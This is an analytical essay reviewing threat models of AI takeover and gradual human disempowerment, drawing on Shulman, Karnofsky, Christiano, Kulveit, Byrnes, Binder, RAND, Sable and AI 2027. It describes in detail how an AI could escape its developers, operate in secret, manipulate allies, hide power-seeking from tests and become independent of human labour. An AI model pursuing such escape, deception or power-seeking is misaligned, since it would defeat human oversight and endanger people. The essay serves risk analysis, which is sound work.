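The AI could also offer rewards. Countries that are behind in AI might give it land, workers and data centres in exchange for technology, especially if it told them that another country would otherwise accept the deal. Shulman cited the Spanish conquest of Mexico as a precedent. A small Spanish force attracted local groups with grievances against the Aztec empire, and those groups provided most of the soldiers who overthrew it. The Spanish later subjugated their allies too. Better guidance and targeting could make an AI's allies more dangerous without many new weapons. Shulman recalled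 that the United States had inflicted roughly a hundred times its own losses in the opening battles of the Iraq wars, largely because its weapons were accurate.

He did not think any of these methods would be enough by itself. When Patel suggested superhuman propaganda, he answered that people resist persuasion and that it was not "a magic weapon", though it might make the difference when combined with the other methods.

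The conquest of Mexico shows that a small force can win by exploiting other people's quarrels, but governments today have had more warning than the Aztecs' enemies did. An AI also depends on its hardware. Shulman gave the example of a model with 80 terabytes of stored parameters, at a time when a leading chip had about 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Running that model would take around a thousand chips, so it could not hide on a gaming computer. It could store a copy of itself cheaply on hard disks, and might develop smaller versions, but he considered the early period its most vulnerable and so expects it to begin in secret if it can.

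### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Shulman's AIs are often far more capable than people, but a takeover might not require that. Holden Karnofsky argued in a 2022 Cold Takes post, *AI could defeat all of us combined*, that AIs with roughly human abilities could outnumber people, acquire more resources, and defeat humanity if they worked together.

The numbers come from the difference between the cost of training an AI and the cost of running it. If training takes $C$ computing operations, and one copy needs $c$ operations per second, the computers used for training could later run

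$$N = \frac{C}{c\,t}$$

copies for a period of $t$ seconds with the same amount of computation. Suppose $C$ is $10^{30}$ and $c$ is $10^{14}$. A year is about $3.2 \times 10^7$ seconds, so $N$ is a little over 300 million. Karnofsky's own estimate was several hundred million copies for a year. A company that had just trained its first human-level AI could thus have as many new workers as there are people in the United States, none of whom would need sleep.

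This calculation fails if Byrnes is right that a human-level AI needs very little computation to train. But his own estimate in *Foom & Doom 1* is similar. He expects that when the first human-level AI appears, the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of them.

A workforce of that size could find security holes, run companies and negotiate with every government at once, even if none of its members was a genius. But it could do only what a person can do from a computer, so it would still need people or machines to mine copper and repair power lines. That need matters a great deal for what happens after the takeover.

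### Ruling people and killing them

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could rule the world without robots by forcing people to work for it. It could also kill everyone without robots, but would probably destroy itself in the process. To kill everyone and keep running, it would need machines that can operate without people. Nanotechnology would be the most convenient kind, but ordinary robots would be enough.

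Disempowering humanity is much easier than exterminating it. An AI dictator would have to get power station staff to come to work, as human dictators have long done. Shulman thinks an AI could do this more effectively than any human dictator. Billions of phones already have cameras and microphones, and an AI with enough computing power could monitor them all.

Patel pointed out that poorly equipped insurgents had beaten the United States in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position in those wars, but that ethics, law and reputation limited how they treated the population. An AI might not accept those limits, he said, and it could identify individual rebels. He concluded that people would have to prevent a takeover well before that stage, because an insurgency would have no realistic chance of reversing it.

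In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation studied the harder outcome, human extinction. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then examined what it would take for nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate overheating of the climate to kill everyone, and what part AI could play in each.

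*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report, concluded that nuclear war was unlikely to cause human extinction, but could not rule it out for disease or climate change caused deliberately. People are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave about 800,000 alive, so an AI would also have to stop the survivors from recovering. The report concluded that an AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control important physical systems, get help from people or deceive them, and be able to keep itself running without them. It did not establish whether an AI could do all this.

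The study gives good reason to doubt stories in which one weapon kills everyone, but it is less reassuring about takeover. The 800,000 scattered survivors would have little chance against an AI that still had working factories, though they might eventually win by outlasting an AI that had none.

### Who would run the power stations?

An AI that still needed people to run its power stations and chip factories would have good reason to keep them alive. *Foom & Doom 1* by Byrnes discusses two ways it could stop needing them. In one, the AI gains power first, and the world spends a few decades building chips and robots before the AI kills anyone. Byrnes thinks this could happen but that the AI would not need to wait. He thinks AIs could wipe out humanity after "very little prep work" and then rebuild until they could run the world alone.

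Suppose everyone died tonight, and the only AI still running was as capable as a great scientist and had one chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots would collect chips and panels from the neighbouring houses, and every additional working chip could run another copy of the AI. They would also build more robots from salvaged parts, so that one could repair another. Solar panels often last 25 years or more, so the AI would have decades to restore some kind of industry.

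An AI with no competitors would not have to reproduce today's chip industry, which companies have spent decades optimising for cost. Some existing machines draw circuits with a beam of electrons, in very fine detail but too slowly for mass production. It could build thousands of these machines and wait longer for its chips.

The reply is that all of these things come from an industrial system that would already be failing. Without staff, most electrical grids would probably shut down within days or weeks. Factories would stop supplying motors, lubricants and spare parts. Many household solar systems switch off automatically when the grid fails, so the robots would have to rewire them before using them. If both robots broke in the first week, the project would fail.

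Much depends on how many chips it takes to run one capable AI. Byrnes guesses that one gaming card would be enough. If the card uses 400 watts and a typical solar panel supplies 80 watts on average, day and night, five panels and some batteries could keep it running. Shulman's 80-terabyte model would need about a thousand chips. According to *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, an eight-chip server uses about 12 kilowatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so a thousand chips would use 1.5 megawatts, the average output of nearly 19,000 panels. The chips would also need fast connections to each other, so the robots could not just gather them from houses. The model could work on many tasks at once, but only in a functioning data centre.

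The AI would also be racing against the failure of its chips. If it starts with $N_0$ of them, and half of those remaining fail every $h$ years, then after $t$ years it has

$$N(t) = N_0\,2^{-t/h}.$$

Suppose an AI collects a million chips and half fail every ten years. If it restarts chip production within 30 years, it will have 125,000 working chips left. After 100 years it will have about 1,000, and after 300 years it will have none. No one has made a careful estimate of how long restarting production would take. A small group of people certainly could not do it in 30 years, but a growing population of tireless engineers with all of science on disk might.

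Shulman's view is somewhere between these positions. He imagines a "seed", an isolated factory that could make the tools to make more tools and eventually rebuild all of industry. It could be less efficient than today's specialised factories, as long as it made new parts faster than its old ones wore out. He calls this a very extreme technological demand. With current technology the seed would have to be enormous, and a smaller one would require inventions that the AI had yet to make.

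A few such seeds would completely change the military situation. Countries avoid nuclear war because they expect to be destroyed in it. An AI might not care about losing most of its copies, since developers routinely create and delete copies during training. It could start a war that ruined everything else and still achieve its goals, as long as some copies and a seed survived.

The thought experiment makes a good case that an AI could survive without human workers, but a poor case that it would choose to try. An AI that waited a few years for people to build robot factories would be in much less danger than one left with two robots and a pile of used chips. It would have reason to take that risk only if it expected to be discovered or expected another AI to act first. Byrnes says his conclusion doesn't depend much on this point, because he thinks the danger remains either way.

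An AI could also avoid the gamble by ruling people first and killing them later, if at all. Threatened or well-paid workers could keep the power grid running while they built the machines that would replace them. Fragile supply chains therefore protect people more against sudden extinction than against dictatorship. Shulman thought the main benefit of having a few large chip suppliers was that governments could regulate AI through them before any takeover began.

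### How fast robots and power could multiply

The time an AI would have to wait depends on how quickly automated industry can grow. Binder estimates this assuming AI that can do all human intellectual work at a competitive cost, but no other new technology. His data are the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and figures on the equipment each industry owns. He uses them to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy without human workers could reproduce itself.

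A simplified version with a single product shows how the calculation works. Let $a$ be the share of output that goes on materials and energy, $k$ the value of the equipment needed for each dollar of yearly output, and $\delta$ the share of equipment that wears out each year. If everything left over goes into new equipment, the growth rate is

$$\lambda = \frac{1-a}{k} - \delta,$$

and the economy doubles every $\ln 2/\lambda$ years. With made-up values of $a = 0.5$, $k = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the growth rate is 0.9 per year and the doubling time is about nine months.

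With the real tables, Binder finds a doubling time of roughly a year, or well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output and because extra factories would have no workers. Robots would remove the second limit at a fairly low cost. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of workers earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much as he expects, growth would not be much slower.

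*The AI industrial explosion, part 1* notes that other researchers who assume full automation have reached similar results. One example is Davidson and Hadshar's 2025 Forethought report, *The industrial explosion*, which describes AI first directing human workers, then running factories where robots build robots, and only then using nanotechnology.

The annual doubling applies to an economy already rebuilt around robots, which barely existed in August 2026. Binder described robot production as "near zero today". Factories have used powerful robotic arms for decades, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. Newer systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000.

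In Binder's model, if AI able to do all human intellectual work arrived now, robot production would rise to tens of millions within a few years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and double again in another two. Thirty million robots working around the clock would put in as many hours as about 130 million people working 2,000 hours a year, roughly three-quarters of the American workforce. An economy that no longer had to feed, house or entertain anyone could do a great deal with that much labor. It therefore looks possible for such an AI to become self-sufficient within several years of its arrival, as long as people cooperate.

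Chips might be an exception. In the discussion of *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, a reader argued that the most advanced chip factories would be very hard to expand quickly, however much money companies spent. Binder answered that chip production was too small a part of the economy to hold back growth much. He acknowledged, though, that he had not studied it in detail and that his data might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. This is a serious gap because the tables show how much an industry buys, but not whether only one company in the world can make what it needs. Another reader suggested that less advanced chips would be easier to produce in bulk, and an AI that had already seized power might find them good enough.

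Electricity generation could grow much faster than in Binder's main estimate. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* details his solar power system, which could double within weeks. If a system takes time $\tau$ to generate the energy used to build it, its doubling time can't be shorter than $\tau \ln 2$. For a present-day economy powered by solar panels, with every industrial input counted, $\tau$ is about 1.6 years. For the new design, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, $\tau$ is about ten days, so the minimum doubling time is about a week. Including the energy needed to build the factories and the delays in production raises this to 16 days. Across several versions of the design, the doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month.

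Most of the saving comes from making the panels very thin and designing them to last one year instead of 25. The design also needs abundant robot labour and a type of solar cell that no company yet makes at scale. It seems physically sound, but the estimate covers only power. In the same analysis, free energy would raise the maximum growth rate of today's kind of industry from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, cutting the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. The improvement is limited because factories would still need machine tools and steel. Binder thinks robots and chips could be slower still, since their supply chains are longer.

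A power system that wears out in a year would also be very badly suited to an AI that had just fought a war. If the panel factories stopped for 12 months, the AI would lose most of its electricity. It would need old-fashioned, durable panels to survive a long interruption.

Earlier designers of self-copying machines were sometimes careless in estimating growth. Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself* describes a proposal for solar-powered robots called auxons, which would scoop up desert soil and turn it into more robots and solar panels. The colony would start at the size of a football field and double every six months, which was supposed to let it cover North America in ten years. But the 20 doublings in that time would cover only an area about the size of Delaware, and covering the continent would take about 16 years.

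Shulman is more optimistic than Binder about how fast machines could multiply. In an interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), he argued that because some complex organisms copy themselves in days, a machine economy that copied itself every few months might be a conservative guess. A participant in the discussion of *The industrial explosion* went further and proposed growing tissue as fast as fruit flies, which can double their total mass in one to three days, and reshaping it into large biological robots. But *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* points out that algae, though they multiply quickly, cannot generate electricity or carry it over long distances. An organism engineered to do factory work would also be close to the kind of nanotechnology that these scenarios are supposed to avoid.

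All these figures describe how fast growth could be, not how fast it will be. The post that introduced Forethought's interview with Binder objected that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". Governments might restrict robots, and full automation might take much longer than he assumes. Binder thinks competition would make restraint hard to maintain, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that didn't.

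The estimates also cast doubt on plans that are both fast and secret. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* describes an AI with neither superhuman intelligence nor nanotechnology. The AI takes over one country through human puppets, builds robotic industry there, much of it underground, and then attacks everyone else. The construction "may take around 1 year", though the hidden industry has to become about as large as the world economy. An industry that began at a thousandth of that size and doubled every year would need ten years to get there, and it would be hard to hide mines and factories from satellites for that long. An AI limited to ordinary machinery would do better to persuade people to build the robots openly.

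### Sable and *AI 2027*

Two stories published in 2025 make this choice differently. One, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is about a fictional AI called Sable. The other is the takeover ending of *AI 2027*, which also has an ending in which people slow down and keep control.

Sable secretly copies itself out of the company that made it. It steals money, rents computers, and gets people to work for it, some of whom don't know what it is. Later it causes a pandemic that leaves survivors with cancer, and people give it more computing power because they need AI to design treatments. The deaths also leave jobs vacant, so companies build robots to fill them. Sable develops molecular machines only after it has become far more intelligent, and it uses them to finish the takeover.

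In *AI 2027*, the AI stays inside its company and gains authority. It advises the American government, which puts it in charge of a huge programme to build robots and weapons because China is doing the same. The two countries' AIs then make a secret deal, and people mistake the result for a peace treaty. In 2030, when robots can do all the necessary work, the AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases.

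| | Sable | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI gets its first power | Stolen money, rented computers and human helpers | Official positions in government and industry |
| Why people build robots | To replace workers lost in the pandemic | To keep up with a rival country |
| When it uses biological weapons | Before it can do without people | After it can do without people |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Arrives late and completes the takeover | Not needed |

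Sable follows much of Shulman's early branch, while *AI 2027* is close to his late one. The difference is clearest in their use of disease. Sable's pandemic has to leave most people alive because they still maintain its computers and will build its robots, whereas the AI in *AI 2027* no longer needs human workers by the time it attacks.

Yudkowsky's own recent story needs nanotechnology much less than his 2022 scenario did. Without the molecular machines at the end, Sable would still have a dependent population and a growing number of robots under its control, but it would have to wait longer before it could do without people.

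*AI 2027* allows only two or three years for robots to take over industry. That is faster than Binder's build-out with existing technology, but not absurdly so, since superintelligent AIs keep improving the factories in the story. Its political assumptions are harder to judge. The scenario requires two rival governments to trust their AIs with industry and weapons at the same time, without either government noticing that the AIs are cooperating. Sable needs less trust from governments at the start, but it has to run undetected on rented chips for a long time, at the stage when Shulman thinks an AI would be easiest to stop.

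## Losing control without any seizure of power

Sable and the AI in *AI 2027* both plan to take power. Some researchers think people could lose control of the future even if no AI had such a plan. Companies, governments and voters would hand over one decision after another to AI systems for ordinary reasons, until they could no longer take them back. This would require no new weapon, and no single AI or company would have to get far ahead of the others.

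### "What failure looks like"

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is the best-known early account of how humans could lose control to AI without any seizure of power. It describes a slow decline and a sudden breakdown, of which only the breakdown requires AI systems that seek power.

The decline happens because trial and error works best on goals that someone can measure quickly. An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. It can't learn in the same way to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly score the answer.

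Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, and victims report all of them. Better policing would prevent 100 burglaries, leaving 900 reports. A reporting form so tedious that 300 victims give up would leave only 700. An AI trained to reduce reported crime would choose the tedious form. Christiano expects similar failures throughout society. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors would grow richer on paper, while their advisers misled them about what their money was achieving.

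People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures. Christiano thinks this would work until society became too complicated for people to understand, after which they would need AI to make the corrections. Developers would have to train that AI on something measurable too. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because for a while they really would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

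People could lose control without any AI being hostile, since each one does roughly what its training rewarded. But Christiano assumes that AI will improve persuasion and manipulation much faster than it improves people's reasoning. If people can use AI to check what other AI systems tell them, they may be able to keep choosing better measures for much longer.

The breakdown begins with AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Good results in training would not reveal this motive, and tests of good behaviour might only teach the systems to hide it. At first they would gain most by being useful, but their incentives would change once society depended so heavily on automation that it could not recover from many systems failing at once. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then make a few systems misbehave, and the disruption would expose others to conditions they had never met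 in training.

The danger depends on the failures being connected. Suppose 100 automated systems run essential services, each has a 1% chance of failing in a given week, and society can cope unless more than 20 fail in the same week. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster that week is about one in $10^{21}$. If all 100 are copies of one model that respond to a shock in the same way, the chance is one in 100.

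These systems do not have to agree on a plan or hate anyone, but some must prefer power to obedience. This makes the breakdown much closer to an ordinary takeover than the decline is. A weakness of this scenario is that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might help people stop the others.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the slow version much further in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need human workers, soldiers and audiences. That need limits how badly they can treat people, though we rarely notice the limit because it has always been there.

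For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies make what people want because people have money, which most of them get by working. If AI does the work, that money stops going to workers. A company that insisted on human oversight of every decision would probably lose business to faster competitors.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers usually disappeared when their community failed. If AI systems could create, spread and act on ideas, an ideology could harm people severely and still flourish.

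The state is the clearest example. Suppose a country has a national income of 100, including 60 in wages, and taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 20%. AI then triples national income, while wages fall to 5% of the total. These numbers are invented, except for the 60% wage share.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 4.5 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 57 |
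| Total revenue | 26 | 61.5 |
| Revenue lost if wages then halve | 35% | 4% |

The government now has more than twice as much money. If it let schools and hospitals decay, the damage to people's earnings would hardly affect its budget. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This isn't inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. But Norway still needs people to staff its army, courts and offices.

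Automated security forces would remove much of that need. Governments today have to keep their soldiers and police reasonably content, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. The danger here is an automated army that always obeys, unlike in Shulman's scenario, where people lose power because the army disobeys. With good enough surveillance, an obedient army could stop protests before they began. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. But a government that took away people's rights would no longer risk a mutiny or a large loss of revenue.

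Taxing AI profits and sharing the money could make up for lost wages, but it would make people depend on the state just as it stopped needing them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that people who study one institution often expect another to fix its problems, when all of them are coming to need people less at the same time. Problems in one institution could also make the others worse. For example, companies that grew rich from automation could lobby for weaker rules and pay for campaigns to make replacing people seem admirable.

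### Would owners, voters and advisers keep control?

Tom Davidson, who built one of the main models of takeoff speed, criticised the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025. He pointed out that people who lose their wages can still own shares and land. Even if AI systems earned money, competition between cheap copies might force their pay down to the cost of the chips they run on. Governments could also tax them. Davidson expects wealth to concentrate among a few people, which is different from all humans losing control.

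Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. Davidson answered that this is already true. But workers who lose their savings today can earn more, whereas people with no useful labour to sell might starve, like a pensioner who loses a pension. Another reply noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidson thought this would favour people who could invest over those who couldn't, but saw no reason it would favour AI. Davidson's argument is stronger. Most people could lose their influence this way, but the replies do not explain why the richest owners would.

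Owners might also have less power than they appear to. Kulveit's example was the British monarchy. The government still collects taxes in the king's name, but he cannot spend them as he likes. A commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed, and Parliament's supporters drove out James II. Later monarchs gave up power more peacefully, partly because they knew what had happened to those two. The example therefore fits a violent takeover at least as well as a gradual loss of control.

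Voting has a similar problem, because AI could change what people want as well as what they know. Davidson expects human customers to keep culture favorable to humans, but Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what customers want. One commenter was more hopeful, arguing that even if supporters of AI rule paid for 99% of AI-written material, the other 1% might be as entertaining as anyone could want, and people might prefer its message.

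Davidson's strongest objection is that, if alignment works, the few dozen people who lead the most powerful countries and AI companies can have honest, superintelligent advisers who warn them when they are about to lose control. These leaders would have every reason to cooperate to prevent it, and their small number would make cooperation easier. Davidson guesses that all humans losing control despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

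The paper's defenders answered that leaders already ignore good advice. Some might knowingly let an AI inherit their domain in exchange for a century of wealth and power, and rivals might have to make the same bargain to keep up. It is also unclear whom a government's AI would serve. The country could become a dictatorship if the AI served the president personally, while officials might approve decisions they had no real power to change if it served the institution.

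Davidson tried to build a stronger version himself. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and most customers prefer an AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. A shrinking minority use honest systems. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely. If AI systems were only slightly misaligned, millions of them could spend years improving alignment while the decline unfolded. If they sabotaged that work, that would be an ordinary takeover attempt.

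He also argued that a gradual problem gives people time to respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) goes further, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes the decline worse and leave out the resistance that decline would provoke. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause a political upheaval before the AI arrives. This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which society declines into disaster without resisting, although an upheaval might also lead to war or repression. Resistance would also need to come early, because strikes have little effect once employers no longer need workers.

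*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the original paper relies on institutions serving people well enough today for public pressure to correct their mistakes. If institutions already serve people badly, the remedies may be weaker than the paper assumes.

Losing influence is also very different from dying. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people receive all income today and their income grows by 3% a year while the whole economy grows by 30%. After 20 years their share is

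$$\left(\frac{1.03}{1.30}\right)^{20} \approx 1\%.$$

They are 80% richer than before, so they may not feel that anything has gone wrong. But the economy is 190 times as large, and if land prices rise in proportion, land costs people about 100 times as much relative to their income. Food and energy could also become expensive if AI-run businesses can pay more for the resources needed to produce them.

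People who owned enough land would be safe for as long as the courts upheld their rights. Davidson also argued that keeping everyone alive would cost very little in such a rich economy. He is probably right, but somebody who still had power would have to choose to pay. Extinction is therefore possible without any deliberate attack, but it requires several more things to go wrong after most people have lost their influence.

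### When it becomes too late

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that the important date is the *point of no return*, when people trying to reduce the danger lose most of their ability to do so. This could come years before AI systems visibly hold power, and even before world output doubles over a four-year period. Humans would still hold every important office in two of his examples. In one, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that nobody can win political support for slowing down. In the other, AI-driven persuasion has left the public and its leaders too divided to take the risk seriously.

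Christiano made a similar point on the podcast AXRP (2021). He thought it would be too late to go back once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers. Those workers would be much more powerful than humans and could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. People would also have no other way to get the work done.

Skills could disappear well before then. Suppose a country automates its power grid in 2035, the last engineers who can run it by hand retire in 2050, and the software stops following commands in 2060. The public would probably date the loss of control to 2060, but the country could not have quickly returned to manual control after 2050. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo that follows the same sequence, from delegation to lost skills to an inability to resist.

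A single date may suggest false precision. Kokotajlo allowed that influence might fade over several years, and that the process might already have begun. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking what share of output AI produces and what share of major corporate decisions it makes. These figures could measure how far the process had gone, but not how much of it people could still reverse.

### How much work AI would have to replace

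Christiano's slow decline could begin once AI made or shaped enough important decisions, even if people still did most of the physical work. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues requires much more automation, because institutions will need people until AI replaces most human labour, probably including manual labour. As long as people grow the food, repair the power lines and guard the prisons, they can refuse to work, and governments have a practical reason to keep them healthy and fairly satisfied. Christiano's breakdown would require similar automation for the AI systems to keep running after society collapses.

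Robots are therefore probably necessary for the most complete loss of control. People might get little warning from their wages as robots spread. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI automates the first tasks, because people are still needed for the rest. Wages then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

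## Whether refuting one technology weakens the case

Readers of titotal's review disagreed about whether an AI takeover would be less likely if Drexler's machines were impossible to build. Some said that confidence in a takeover should fall at least a little, and others said that nanotechnology had only ever been an example.

### What the story is for

A takeover story can be a rough prediction of what will happen. It can also be a proof that at least one route to takeover exists, for someone who can't see how a program on a server could hurt anybody. Or it can be a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably find a better way.

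If the nanotechnology is impossible, a prediction that relies on it is wrong. A proof that uses it to show a route to takeover exists also fails, but another route can replace it, and only one has to work. If the nanotechnology was meant to set a lower bound on what an AI could do, the bound drops to what the next-best method can achieve, which may be much less. Yudkowsky's lower bound was that everyone dies in the same second, without warning. If the best remaining method is to wait for governments to build robot armies, the AI may still win, but it would need years, and people would have many chances to notice.

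The bound supports a more general claim in Yudkowsky's 2022 list, which is on the website of his research institute, MIRI. He claims that a powerful enough mind with a reasonable channel to the outside world could easily gain overwhelming power and stop depending on human infrastructure. Nanotechnology is his "concrete example". He then lists several kinds of AI that would leave no room for a mistake. One has permission to build a nanosystem, and another pays a person to assemble one. Others build a smarter successor on hacked computers, manipulate people as if they were machinery, or improve themselves until they can do some of these things.

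Without nanotechnology, hacking and manipulation remain possible methods, but neither gives the AI a factory. A smarter successor would still need electricity, and an AI that relied on manipulated people would still depend on humans. Yudkowsky would need robots or something else to support the claim that an AI could become independent of people.

### Losing to Kasparov

The best argument for ignoring the details of a takeover is an analogy with chess. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* points out that a weak player can't predict Garry Kasparov's moves but can predict that he will win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't guess each turn but still expects to arrive. In both cases, knowing somebody's goal and skill is enough to predict the result. If AI is to humanity as Kasparov is to a beginner, refuting one technology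 hardly matters, just as a beginner who tries an attack and loses learns very little about what Kasparov would do.

Patel put this argument to Shulman in their 2023 interview. Shulman replied that even a beginner can describe how strong players win: they build up a better position and later convert it into captures. Nobody can name the software flaw that an AI would exploit, but people know a lot about hacking, weapons and political bargaining. They can ask how far an AI would get if it were at least as good at politics as effective human politicians. He thinks that if an event is quite likely, it shouldn't be very hard to sketch several coherent versions of it.

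Shulman's test is more useful, because the chess prediction assumes that the stronger player starts with enough to win, which is what people dispute about takeover. Kasparov has a long record of beating weaker players from the normal starting position, but he might well lose to an amateur if he started with only a king and two pawns. The airport prediction likewise depends on the friend knowing the city and on there being a road. An AI would start with a great advantage in thought and almost no hardware, and we can't learn from the analogy which matters more.

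Passing Shulman's test is only modest evidence, though, since novelists often write coherent accounts of unlikely events. Failing it would be more informative, because if many capable people found no plausible route after years of looking, that would be a good reason to doubt that one exists.

### The ship and the saboteur

Commenters on titotal's review argued the same point using the example of a ship. Alice says ten times that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, an expert, shows that the boilers are fine, and Alice then says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She could still be right that it will sink, but her listeners should trust that prediction somewhat less.

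One reply was that the theory was really about a saboteur on board, and the boilers were just one thing he might use. But if people kept asking how he could sink the ship and were always told about the boilers, learning that the boilers are safe is still some evidence that he can't sink it. A defender of the theory said his own estimate would stay at 56.4% because any change would be too small to measure. His opponent asked him to imagine that the ten most plausible plans had all failed. That would surely lower the estimate, so one failure should lower it by some smaller amount.

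A short calculation shows how much. Let $P$ be the initial probability that the saboteur can sink the ship by some method, and let $q$ be the chance that the named method works if he can. Once people learn that this method fails, the probability becomes

$$\frac{P(1-q)}{1-Pq}.$$

An initial estimate of $P = 0.6$ falls to 57% if $q$ is 0.1, 43% if $q$ is 0.5, and 13% if $q$ is 0.9. If ten independent methods each have a $q$ of 0.1 and all fail, the estimate falls to 34%.

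The commenters' underlying disagreement was about $q$. Someone who mentioned nanotechnology as a casual illustration can set $q$ low and barely change their mind, but then the example never gave the theory much support. Yudkowsky made a stronger claim, writing that detailed analysis had found what "definitely look like physically attainable lower bounds". This suggests a high $q$ and a large loss of support if the machines prove impossible. He could still remain confident if he was already nearly certain. With $P = 0.99$ and $q = 0.9$, his estimate would fall only to 91%, although his doubt would grow from 1% to 9%.

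The evidence against nanotechnology is also weaker than Bob's evidence against the boilers. His inspection ruled them out completely, whereas the failed work on diamond only makes one kind of nanotechnology look difficult.

### Three routes with invented odds

Most defenders of the takeover argument say it doesn't depend on any one route. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the standard terms. In a conjunctive model, disaster needs several conditions at once, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so disaster is at least as likely as the most likely of them.

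In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) wrote that most possible outcomes end in ruin and that humanity would have to steer a narrow course to avoid it. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) similarly lists several advantages, including speed and mathematical ability, any one of which might let an AI quickly outperform people.

How much a second or third route adds depends on whether it works in cases where the others fail. Suppose an AI could take over with molecular machines with probability 0.4, with an automated army that stops obeying with probability 0.3, and with biological threats that buy it time to build robots with probability 0.3. These numbers are invented. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is

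$$1 - (0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.7) \approx 0.71.$$

If the routes succeed independently, the probability that at least one works without the molecular machines is $1 - (0.7 \times 0.7) = 0.51$. But the routes may instead succeed in nested sets of possible worlds, so that the army and the threats work only in worlds where the molecular machines would also have worked. The total probability is then 0.4, and it falls to 0.3 if nanotechnology is impossible.

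| How the routes are related | Chance that at least one works | Without nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| No two work in the same world | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Independent | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| All need one shared condition | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Nested | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The individual odds are the same in every row, yet the total ranges from 40% to certainty. Simply counting routes therefore says very little.

The row with a shared condition is probably the most realistic. All three routes need AI systems that want power and can hide this from their developers, a condition with a probability of 0.5 in the table. If it holds, the routes succeed independently with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, so each route's overall probability is unchanged. No number of additional routes that depend on this condition could raise the total above 0.5. Refuting nanotechnology lowers the total by about 6 percentage points,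 whereas an argument that halved the probability of the shared condition would lower it by 24.

Routes add more to the case when their requirements differ. Christiano's slow decline doesn't need AI systems that seek power. Nor do some versions of what Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions interact until society can't recover. Blocking one route may also make another more likely. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that some risks are a reason to restrict advanced models to governments and trusted parties, while the risk of concentrated power is a reason to do the opposite.

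None of this shows what the real odds are. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts forecasts of AI catastrophe with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. Anyone with the same records could check his figure. There are no such records for AI takeovers, so the table only illustrates how the argument works.

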